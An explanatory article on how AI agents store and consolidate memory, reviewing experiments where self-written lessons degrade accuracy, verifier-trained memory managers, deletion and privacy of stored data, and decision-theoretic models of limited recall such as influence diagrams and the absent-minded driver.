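Many agents store lessons about how to do tasks, as well as facts. After each task or batch of tasks, the model combines the new experience with its old lessons. Zhang and colleagues tested this on household chores, science experiments, online shopping, everyday apps and ARC-AGI Stream, a set of grid puzzles. The models followed prompts and their weights did not change, so no reward encouraged them to distort anything.

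In each puzzle, the agent sees pairs of grids and writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by recoloring the largest object. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them.

After GPT-5.4 consolidated all the solutions into memory in one pass, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it instead updated its memory after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10 (52.6%). The paper's abstract reports a 54% failure rate, but the rate from these counts is 47.4%.

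The fall from 100% exaggerates the damage because the researchers had picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had just solved, and it doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. Ten repeated runs give a better comparison. One-pass consolidation averaged 70.0%, and step-by-step updates averaged 55.8%. Both used the same solutions, so the 14-point gap comes from how the model updated its memory.

The researchers also tested 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory:

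| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The lessons left GPT-5.4 unable to solve 11 of the puzzles but made it better at some of the others. Its average hardly changed after the first round, so it must have solved the remaining 22 about 83% of the time.

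In one example, a memory built from 19 puzzles shrank over ten rounds to a single recipe: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color. Its program was correct on all ten test grids without the memory, but when given the memory, it followed the recipe and failed on all ten.

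### Newer agents

Zhang and colleagues also gave four newer models full control over their memory in the coding agent OpenCode, and tested them on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, but Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its starting score. The declines are probably somewhat overstated, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

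Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the context doesn't explain the losses.

### How the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms, one of which is misgrouping, where the model merges experiences that have little in common. When the model had to write lessons from every batch of eight puzzles, it often combined puzzles with different rules. It could tell the six kinds of puzzle apart, since it eventually kept examples of all six when it was free to do so.

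Another is interference, in which a lesson that no longer states when it applies misleads the agent on other tasks. The instruction about the desk lamp is one example. Such entries also crowded out useful details, such as the fact that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. With the original memory, Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 chores. After GPT-5-nano had rewritten the memory 200 times, Qwen completed 22, compared with 19 without any memory. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger one might have done less damage.

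The last mechanism is overfitting. After repeated practice on one kind of puzzle, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Models can also invent lessons. When GPT-5.4's history included failed attempts, it stored detailed instructions for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, though none of the puzzles worked this way. The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs.

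To find out which part of an update does the damage, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it changed its memory after each puzzle:

| Allowed changes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, accuracy was 38.6%. Banning rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging step, recovered only seven points of accuracy. Hiding the old entries recovered another 20, which suggests that early mistakes also mislead the model when it writes later lessons. Hiding them did not help with batches of eight.

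Deleting entries improved the memory here, whereas Mem0's developers dropped deletion. The difference may be due to what the agents stored. An agent loses little by deleting a bad lesson, but if it deletes a fact about a user's first dog, it may have no way to recover it.

### Keeping the raw episodes

In the study's control, shown in the last row of the table, the agent kept the puzzles and their solutions as examples, and its accuracy did not decline as they accumulated. On household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time with separate summaries of past tasks, compared with 57% to 75% for three methods that distill lessons from them. An's comparison of conversation excerpts with extracted facts also favored the excerpts.

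Raw episodes don't always work best. On tasks with everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from a method called ACE and at most 70% with the summaries.

Another safeguard is gated consolidation, which lets the agent decide whether to write a lesson. Given this choice, agents filled their memory with raw examples and wrote few lessons. The examples provided most of the benefit, and accuracy fell to the no-memory level when agents had only the lessons. Waiting for more evidence before consolidating also helped, as GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it had to consolidate after every puzzle and 59.0% when it did so in batches of 32.

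### How TrustMem checks each update

TrustMem instead trains the memory manager to make better edits. After each chunk of text, a verifier compares the manager's edits with the chunk and the affected entries. The verifier is a language model whose weights stay fixed, and it checks the update for

- coverage, meaning that it keeps the important information from the chunk,
- preservation, meaning that it doesn't delete or alter valid older information without good reason, and
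- faithfulness, meaning that the chunk or the older memory supports everything new.

The verifier also gives the update a score from 0 to 1, which forms a small part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1R_{\text{ver}} + 0.05R_{\text{eff}} + 0.1R_{\text{type}}$$

Apart from the verifier's score, the terms are much like those in Mem-α's reward: answers, working edits, compactness and the form of entries.

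The exact scores may be unreliable, so TrustMem also uses them to rank rival updates. The manager proposes eight updates for the same chunk and the same earlier memory. If the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.15, training uses those two updates to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_\theta^{+} - \ell_\theta^{-}) - (\ell_{\text{ref}}^{+} - \ell_{\text{ref}}^{-})\big]\Big)$$

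Here ℓ is the average log probability per token of the better (+) or worse (−) update, according to the manager (θ) or a fixed reference model (ref). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. The loss falls when the gap in ℓ between the better and worse updates is larger for the manager than for the reference model. Ranking raised the average on Mem-α's validation set to 66.3, from 60.3 when the scores were used only as a reward.

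### Whether a verifier can certify its own work

*TRUSTMEM* reports how many updates contained a major error. The rates for the best rival in this table follow from the reported reductions.

| Error | TrustMem | Best rival | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| Corruption | 0.14% | 0.67% | 79.1% |
| Invention | 0.01% | 0.02% | 50.0% |

The reduction in invention means little because it could reflect only one or two cases. A rate of 0.01% is one update in 10,000, and the 463 test examples would have to average about 22 updates each to reach that total.

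The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and its error definitions closely match the verifier's three checks. The manager was therefore trained to pass much the same test that was later used to evaluate it. Any mistakes that both the verifier and the judge miss would remain uncorrected in training and would not appear in the results. The paper reports no comparison with human judgments.

Both models also accept claims that the older memory supports. As with MaxIM's consistency reward, an invented claim therefore counts as an error only when it first enters memory.

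On HaluMem, an outside benchmark, TrustMem stored 56.7% of the expected facts, and 67.8% of its entries were accurate. These results look much worse than the error rates above, but they don't directly contradict them because they measure entries rather than updates. *TRUSTMEM* also reports a score of 69.5 on a combined measure of extraction, compared with 57.3 for the best earlier system in its comparison. That comparison leaves out MemOS, which scored 79.7 in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

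TrustMem's low rate of wrong answers on HaluMem, 6.1%, is also doubtful. Its shares of correct, wrong and missing answers add up to 74%, which leaves about a quarter of the answers unexplained. For the systems that Chen and colleagues tested, the three shares add up to 100%.

The validation average dropped when training left out the verifier's score. This is the best evidence for the verifier, because the average depends on answers to questions and not on that score. The verifier seems useful for training, but a good score from it does not show that a memory is accurate.

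### Version histories and the right to deletion

A version history lets an agent recover information that a bad update removed. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that never overwrites an entry. Kumiho marks one version of each entry as current and keeps the others for auditing.

Old versions don't help if the first one was already wrong. In such cases, Jiang and colleagues' repair system, MemDoctor, goes back to the original message. On 1,711 questions, it corrected 94 wrong answers but made 44 right answers wrong.

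Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw histories can't grow forever and that agents will eventually need reliable lessons. Old text is also a problem when a user asks the agent to forget something. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) give the example of an assistant that copies a user's new door code into a summary, a separate fact and a profile, so deleting the user's message leaves three copies. They also found that Mem0 wrote the text of each deleted memory into its history table.

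In the largest test, someone with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each entry with its own key and destroying the deleted message's key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied those secrets into other entries.

Their own system, Linera, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that entry. When the user deletes a message, the software destroys the message's key, and every entry derived from that message becomes unreadable, even in backups. None of the 71 secrets could then be recovered.

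But Linera also erases entries that the model merely wrote with the deleted message in view. If each entry draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, an entry survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

Deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the entries when the model worked from four messages at a time. It erased 73.0% when the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, so an entry typically drew on more than a hundred messages. The agent can rewrite the lost entries only if it has kept the remaining messages.

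Developers therefore face a tradeoff in how much an agent should consolidate at once. Small batches limit how much a deletion destroys, but GPT-5.4 wrote better lessons from large batches.

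## Memory as a decision in an influence diagram

An agent that writes a note for later use makes two decisions: what to write, and what to do after reading it. The best choice for each depends on the other. Influence diagrams, a notation from decision theory, make it possible to calculate the value of the note and see how training can converge on the wrong one.

### Influence diagrams and no-forgetting

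Howard and Matheson introduced influence diagrams in 1981, according to *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000). Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities, the payoffs that the decision maker wants to maximize. An arrow into a chance event or a utility means that the event or utility depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision means that the decision maker knows the starting node's value when deciding.

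A decision rule gives an action for every combination of values that the decision maker might see. Solving the diagram means finding the set of rules, one per decision, with the highest expected utility.

Traditional influence diagrams assume no-forgetting, also called perfect recall, which means that at each decision the decision maker remembers everything it knew at earlier decisions and the choices it made. Khaled, Hansen and Yuan (2013) explain in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* that this makes decision rules very large, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of remembered facts.

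### The pig breeder

Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the no-forgetting assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In their limited memory influence diagrams, a decision maker knows only the values of the variables with arrows into the decision.

Their example is a breeder who raises a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and can give it an injection for 100 kroner. The test detects 80% of sick pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The injection makes recovery more likely and new infection less likely.

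At the third decision, a breeder with full records knows three test results and two earlier treatment choices. These five yes-or-no facts allow 32 possible situations and about 4.3 billion possible treatment rules. A breeder without records knows only the pig's age and the latest test result, which leaves four possible rules for each month.

| Plan | Expected income after treatment costs |
|---|---|
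| Always treat | 586 kroner |
| Never treat | 669 |
| Treat after every positive test | 718 |
| Best plan without records | 727 |
| Best plan with full records | 729 |

The best plan without records is to skip treatment in the first month and then treat after a positive test. Full records add only two kroner per pig, so a breeder could reasonably skip them if they cost more. Forgetting does little harm here because the breeder can learn most of what matters from the latest test.

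### Adding a memory

In the pig example, the breeder does not choose what to forget. To model an agent that chooses what to remember, one can add a decision whose value is the only information about the past available at a later decision.

Suppose an agent sees two bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can store only one bit. Later it receives a question about A with probability 0.8 or about B with probability 0.2. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

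The diagram has six nodes. The bits A and B and the question are chance events. The memory is the writer's decision and has arrows from A and B. The answer is the reader's decision and has arrows from the memory and the question, but none from A or B. The utility depends on A, B, the question and the answer.

If the writer stores A, the reader can answer every question about A and has to guess about B:

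$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

If the writer stores B, the expected payoff is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The writer could also store a combination of the two bits, such as whether both are 1. The reader would then answer either question correctly 75% of the time. No use of the single bit of memory earns more than 0.9, while an agent that forgot nothing would earn 1.

The systems in earlier sections can be drawn the same way. A running summary is a chain of memory decisions, each based on the previous memory and a new observation. An untrained retriever is a chance event between the memory and the reader. Mem-α's reward for compactness would add an arrow directly from the memory to the utility. The two-bit diagram has no such arrow, so the writer can gain only by improving the reader's answer. Theorists call this an instrumental control incentive.

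### How a writer and a reader get stuck

Suppose the writer stores B and the reader expects B, so they earn 0.6. The stored bit has no label, so if the writer alone switches to storing A, the reader mistakes it for B. The reader is then right only half the time about B and still guesses about A, so the payoff falls to 0.5. The reader gains nothing by changing alone, because the memory contains no information about A.

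| | Reader expects B | Reader expects A | Reader repeats the bit for both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer stores B** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Writer stores A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The stuck pair earns 0.4 less than an agent with perfect recall. Lack of space causes 0.1 of that loss, and the other 0.3 arises because the two rules have converged on the wrong bit. None of the loss comes from a reward for leaving A out.

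The last column shows a way out. The reader was already guessing about A, so it can repeat the stored bit for both questions without lowering the reward. The writer then gains by switching to storing A. But the reader has no incentive to change first, because its change alone doesn't raise the reward.

A small change to the payoffs removes this way out. If the answer "I don't know" has a payoff of 0.6, the stuck reader gives that answer to every question about A, and the pair's payoff is 0.68. If either the writer or the reader changes alone, the payoff now falls, although they could reach 0.92 together by storing A.

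### Improving one rule at a time

Lauritzen and Nilsson propose a method called single policy updating, which finds the best rule for one decision while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next decision. It stops when a full round fails to raise the payoff. The result is a local optimum, where no change to a single rule would raise the payoff.

On the pig problem without records, the method starts from random treatment, with an expected income of 644 kroner, and raises this to 667, then 690, and finally 727, the best possible.

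On the two-bit problem, the same random start earns 0.5, and the method can stop improving there. When the writer stores a random bit and the reader ignores it, changing only one of them doesn't raise the score.

Memory-R1's training has a similar structure, since it trains the manager with a fixed reader and then the reader with a fixed manager. Other systems train writing and reading together, in small steps, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In the original game, let ε be the probability that the writer stores A instead of B. Let δ be the probability that the reader, when asked about A, repeats the stored bit instead of guessing. If the reader always repeats the bit when asked about B, the expected payoff is

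$$0.6 - 0.1\varepsilon + 0.4\varepsilon\delta$$

Near the stuck pair, ε and δ are both close to zero, and storing A more often lowers the payoff. It helps only once δ exceeds 0.25. Exploration can solve this because the reader gains by raising δ as long as the writer sometimes stores A. But training also pushes ε down, so the writer may stop storing A before the reader has learned to use it.

### Why the general problem is hard

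Checking every combination of rules avoids local optima in a small diagram. The pig problem without records has 64 combinations and the two-bit problem has 256, not counting random rules, which can't do better. The number of combinations grows too fast for this to work on large diagrams.

*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that solving these diagrams is NP-complete even when the graph contains no loops and each variable has at most three values. No known algorithm solves every such diagram in time polynomial in its size. When variables can take many values, as a text memory does, there is probably not even an efficient method that guarantees a payoff within a fixed factor of the best.

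These results concern the worst case. Mauá and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ combinations of rules. Limited memory can even make the search easier. Khaled and colleagues point out that histories the decision maker can't tell apart lead to the same decision, so an algorithm can merge them.

Another approach is to calculate how far a plan could be from the best one. Lauritzen and Nilsson gave the pig breeder extra information, including the pig's true health in the previous month, which made the problem easy to solve. The best plan then earned 732 kroner. The best plan without that information can't earn more, so the 727-kroner plan was within 5 kroner of it.

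### The value of information

The value of information measures how much it helps to see something before deciding. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define it as the difference between two maximum payoffs, one with an arrow from an observation *X* to a decision *D* and one without it:

$$\mathrm{VoI} = \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{X \to D}[U] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}^{X \not\to D}[U]$$

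Here π stands for the full set of decision rules, so every rule can adjust when the arrow is added or removed. The two-bit example gives these values:

| What the decision maker sees | Best payoff with it | Best payoff without it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader sees the memory | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Writer sees A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Writer sees B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reader sees the question | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
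| Writer also sees the question | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Seeing the question doesn't help the reader, which can do no better than repeat A whatever the question is. It would help the writer, which could then choose what to store based on the question, as MemAgent does.

A deletion test, such as the one in Hindsight Memory-PRM, instead measures what a stored entry is worth under the current rules. In the stuck pair, deleting the stored bit lowers the payoff from 0.6 to 0.5, so storing B earns positive credit. If the writer tried storing A, it would earn no credit, because this reader can't use A. Accurate credit for each entry can therefore reinforce a poor arrangement.

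### Soluble and insoluble diagrams

The exact probabilities and payoffs are often unknown, but the graph alone can still show that some observations are worthless. A graphical test is complete if it identifies every observation that the graph alone can show to be worthless.

Such a test exists for soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if there is an order of decisions in which the best rule for each one doesn't depend on the rules chosen for those before it. Formally, for every decision *D*ᵢ,

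$$\Pi_{<i} \perp U(D_i) \mid \mathrm{Fa}(D_i)$$

where Π₍<i₎ stands for the rules of the decisions earlier in the order, *U*(*D*ᵢ) for the utilities that *D*ᵢ can affect, and Fa(*D*ᵢ) for the decision itself and everything the decision maker sees when making it. The symbol ⊥ means that the rules give no further information about those utilities.

Nilsson and Lauritzen show that every diagram with no-forgetting is soluble. One can find the best rule for the last decision, treat that decision as a chance event, and work backward.

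The test repeatedly removes arrows into decisions when the graph shows that they carry no useful information beyond what the decision maker already sees. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that an arrow from a chance event remains exactly when the observation has positive value for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. The observation may still have no value in a particular problem.

An influence diagram isn't soluble if the writer's and reader's best rules depend on each other. When the reader sees a 1, the best answer depends on whether the writer's rule is to store A or B. The writer's best rule, in turn, depends on how the reader will interpret the bit, so neither rule can be worked out first. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) draws such dependencies as arrows between the rules, which here form a cycle.

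If the reader could also see A and B, the cycle would disappear, but there would be no need for a memory. The pig problem without records is also insoluble, so single policy updating was not guaranteed to find the best plan there, although it did.

The complete test is also limited to observations of chance events, so it does not cover the observation of a memory, which is an earlier decision.

### A partial test for insoluble diagrams

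*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) starts with an even simpler case. One decision maker sees a coin flip and makes a choice. A later one has to name the coin's result without having seen the flip. The best expected payoff is 1 if the second can see the first's choice and 0.5 if it can't, so remembering a decision can be valuable.

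Their main theorem extends this to a wide class of graphs. It requires that every decision can affect the payoff and that each observation carries information about the payoff that the decision maker's other observations don't provide. A third, stricter condition also takes the other decisions and their observations into account. If all three conditions hold throughout the graph, every observation has positive value in at least one problem with that graph. The two-bit diagram meets these conditions.

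This is only part of a complete test. An older criterion can prove that some observations are worthless in insoluble diagrams, but researchers don't know whether it finds every worthless observation.

One obstacle is that information can travel through other decisions. In an example by Carey and colleagues, one decision passes on a value, and another passes on the same value but flips it whenever a hidden bit is 1. A later decision maker can recover the hidden bit by comparing the two, so seeing the bit directly adds no information.

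### What the model leaves out

These diagrams assume each variable has finitely many possible values. A memory of 1,000 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values, far too many to list in a table of rules.

A text note can also include a label for the fact it records. A reader who knows English understands "A is 1" even if every earlier note was about B, so the writer can switch to A without confusing the reader. In the two-bit example, the label would take up one bit, which could store the other fact instead. In a real memory, it takes a few words. Language models are therefore less likely to get stuck in this way than the example suggests, though the problem could return if joint training led them to a private shorthand.

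An influence diagram also represents each decision rule as a table whose entries can change independently. A language model's choices all come from the same weights, so training on one case affects its behavior in others. MemAgent uses one model to write and read memory, so training that changes the writer also changes the reader.

The most serious omission for an everyday assistant is uncertainty about future tasks. The two-bit example gives the probability of each question. If the user actually asked about B 80% of the time, storing A would earn 0.6 instead of 0.9.

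*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) notes that payoffs may be hard to specify, or may change with context, in settings that involve people or language models. It therefore finds the largest factor, across all possible sets of nonnegative payoffs, by which extra information could raise the best expected payoff. With the original payoffs in the two-bit example, perfect recall raises the best expected payoff from 0.9 to 1, a factor of 1.11. If a right answer about B had four times the payoff of one about A, both questions would carry equal weight and the factor would be 1.33.

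Their calculation covers agents that forget what they saw or chose, but not those that can't tell whether they have already faced the same decision, such as the absent-minded driver in game theory. Even so, Berker and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, finding the largest gain from perfect recall is harder than finding the largest gain from perfect information, which is NP-complete. A developer who doesn't know the future tasks could use such a limit to judge how much performance an agent might lose by forgetting, but the limit would be hard to compute in general.

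## Imperfect recall and the choice to forget

The writer and the reader in the two-bit example each know which decision they face, but some forgetful agents don't, and it is unclear whether those agents should stick to a plan they made earlier. A separate puzzle is why an agent would choose to forget information, since it could always keep the information and ignore it.

### Two kinds of imperfect recall

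Fox and colleagues call an agent forgetful if it has lost an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. They call it absent-minded if it can't remember whether it has made a decision at all.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) illustrates forgetfulness with a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper can cover that side. If she picks at random each time, her choices differ half the time, and those shots fail whatever the goalkeeper does. She could avoid both problems by flipping a coin once and remembering the result. Without that memory, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone).

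The shooter can at least use different rules for her first and second choices, but an absent-minded agent has to use the same rule for both because the two situations look the same to it.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why AI agents may have imperfect recall even though computers have plenty of reliable memory. Privacy rules may forbid a driving assistant to store information about the driver. Copies of one program may run on many phones that can't communicate. Developers may also test an agent in a simulation, and the copy that acts in the real world doesn't know what the tested copy did.

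### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example. A driver plans the trip home before setting out. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember having passed one.

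A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Randomizing works better. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the expected payoff is

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps here only because the driver is absent-minded. In a problem without opponents, an agent that is forgetful but not absent-minded always has a fixed plan at least as good as any random one.

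Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Over many trips under this plan, the driver reaches the first exit every time and the second exit two thirds of the time, so 60% of the exits reached are first exits. If the driver holds this belief fixed and chooses a new *p* for the rest of the trip, the expected payoff seems to be

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p)$$

The second term covers the case in which the driver is already at the second exit. The total is highest, at 1.8, when *p* = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. The driver therefore wants to switch, despite always having known that this moment would come. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because neither the driver's information nor preferences have changed.

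Switching would be a mistake, because a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would earn only 1 on average. The calculation goes wrong because the 60% belief is correct only for someone who has been continuing with probability 2/3. If the driver adjusts the belief to match the new plan, chooses again and keeps repeating this, the probability of continuing settles at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this is the only plan the driver would never want to revise while driving, but it earns only 1.19 on average.

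### Controlling only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit controls only the choice made there and has to take the behavior at the other exit as given.

Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now has an expected payoff of

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$$

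Continuing now leads either to the second exit, where the driver can expect a payoff of 2, or to the motel:

$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$$

The two choices are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test, provided the driver's beliefs match how often the plan leads to each exit.

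*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to critics, argues that the test doesn't settle the matter. The driver will face identical circumstances at the next exit, so a change of mind now may be evidence of a change of mind there. Both sides agree that a driver should commit to the best initial plan, but they disagree about why a rational driver at an exit would keep to it.

Wei Dai, in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, suggests a simpler answer. At every exit, the driver can remember or recompute the best initial plan and carry it out, without asking which exit this is. This also works for a driver who can't randomize, whose best plan is to continue at every exit. In that case, the test that allows only the present choice to change has no stable answer, because a driver who always continues would expect to gain by exiting once, and a driver who always exits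 would expect to gain by continuing once.

A commenter on Dai's post explains why the original plan is worth 1.33 in the bar but 1.6 at an exit. The higher figure counts each trip that reaches the second exit twice, although the trip pays only once. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives a similar example with bets. A car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and its absent-minded passenger can buy a $30 ticket at each one. Every ticket pays $100 if the car passes both exits.

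Before the trip, the chance of a payout is 1/4, so a single ticket would lose $5 on average. At an exit, the passenger should put the chance at 1/3, so a ticket gains $3.33 on average. Both calculations are correct because a passenger who buys at every exit holds two tickets on the trips that reach the second exit, and only those trips can pay.

### Why free information does no harm

Forgetting costs the driver a lot, since a driver who could count exits would always earn 4. But Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external aid to memory, so they leave open how much memory an agent should choose to have. A classic argument, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1967, implies that the agent should keep everything if four premises hold:

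1. Getting, storing and using the information costs nothing.
2. The available actions and their consequences don't depend on whether the agent has the information.
3. The agent that uses the information has the same goals as the agent that decides whether to keep it.
4. The agent interprets the information correctly and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Let *a*\* be the best action without the information. After learning *x*, the agent can still choose *a*\*, so the best action given *x* must be at least as good:

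$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid x] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U(a^*) \mid x]$$

This is true for every *x*, so it is also true on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid x]\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U(a^*)]$$

The same reasoning applies to a stored record, because a later self that can read it can also ignore it. Forgetting can therefore help only if one of the premises is false. Language models often violate the fourth premise, as GPT-5.4 did when it solved fewer puzzles after reading its own lessons. The other three can be false even when every decision maker is fully rational.

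### Storage costs and people who react

The first premise fails whenever storage or reading carries a penalty. In the two-bit example, storing the second bit would raise the best expected payoff from 0.9 to 1. If storing it carried a penalty of 0.15, the penalty would outweigh the gain of 0.1, and the agent should leave the bit out. A reward that subtracts points for stored text imposes this kind of penalty on purpose.

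The second premise fails when other people change their behavior because of what the agent knows. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a shopkeeper who sees the same customer on two days. The customer places the same value on the product both days, and that value is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The shopkeeper doesn't know this amount but can learn about it from the first day's sale.

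If the shopkeeper remembers, a purchase today reveals that the customer is willing to pay more tomorrow. The customer knows this and hesitates to buy. In equilibrium, the shopkeeper charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who value the product at 0.6 or more buy it. The next day, these customers face a price of 0.6 and everyone else faces 0.3. Average revenue is

$$0.4 \times (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45$$

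A shopkeeper who is sure to forget the first day charges 0.5 on both days. Customers have no reason to hold back from buying, so half of them buy on both days, and average revenue rises to 0.5.

In this example, the shopkeeper gains 0.05 by forgetting, but customers lose 0.075 on average. More than half of this loss falls on customers who value the product at 0.6 or more, because they pay 1 over the two days instead of 0.9. Customers who value it between 0.3 and 0.5 no longer buy it at all.

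The gain also depends on customers trusting the shopkeeper to forget. If the shopkeeper secretly kept a record, customers would behave as before on the first day. On the second, the shopkeeper could offer a price of 0.25 to those who hadn't bought, which would raise average revenue to 0.5625. Because the shopkeeper can gain by breaking a promise to forget, customers have little reason to believe it unless they can check.

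### Later selves with different goals

The third premise fails when an agent's goals change over time. Economists have studied this mostly in people who give too much weight to immediate costs. Carrillo and Mariotti showed in 2000 that such a person may avoid free information because a later self would misuse it. In 2002, Bénabou and Tirole applied the idea to memory. In their model, a person can suppress bad news about their abilities so that a later self doesn't give up.

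Suppose a project takes effort worth 4 and yields 10 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 90% normally and 50% after bad news, which arrives half the time. The earlier self wants to go ahead in either case, since the expected gain is 5 without bad news and 1 with it. The later self has to make the effort and counts the future reward at only 60% of its value, so it goes ahead only if the chance of success is at least 67%.

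If the record always includes the bad news, the later self gives up whenever there is any, so the earlier self's expected payoff is half of 5, or 2.5. If the earlier self always deletes the bad news, the later self sees an empty record every time. Because it knows the record would be empty either way, it puts the chance of success at 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, and goes ahead. The earlier self's expected payoff rises to 3, even though the deletion doesn't fool the later self.

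### What an empty record reveals

In general, a later self that knows the deletion policy can treat silence as evidence. Suppose the earlier self deletes bad news with probability *d*. A record is empty either because there was no bad news, which has probability 1/2, or because the earlier self deleted it, which has probability *d*/2. The probability that an empty record hides bad news is therefore

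$$P(\text{bad news} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{d/2}{1/2 + d/2} = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

If the earlier self never deletes anything, an empty record proves there was no bad news. If it deletes all bad news, an empty record provides no information, and the probability of bad news stays at 1/2.

Deletion can therefore backfire by making good records less believable. Suppose the later self in the project example counts the future payoff at half its value, so it needs an 80% chance of success.

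| Share of bad news deleted | Chance an empty record hides bad news | Chance of success if empty | Later self's choice if empty | Earlier self's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | Go ahead | 2.50 |
| One third | 25% | 80% | Go ahead | 2.67 |
| Half | 33% | 77% | Give up | 0 |
| All | 50% | 70% | Give up | 0 |

The best policy is to delete a third of the bad news, but the earlier self would have trouble keeping to it. As long as the later self goes ahead when the record is empty, the earlier self gains 1 from each deletion, so it is tempted to delete all the bad news. The later self expects this and gives up every time, which leaves the earlier self with 0. If nobody could edit the record, the earlier self would get 2.5.

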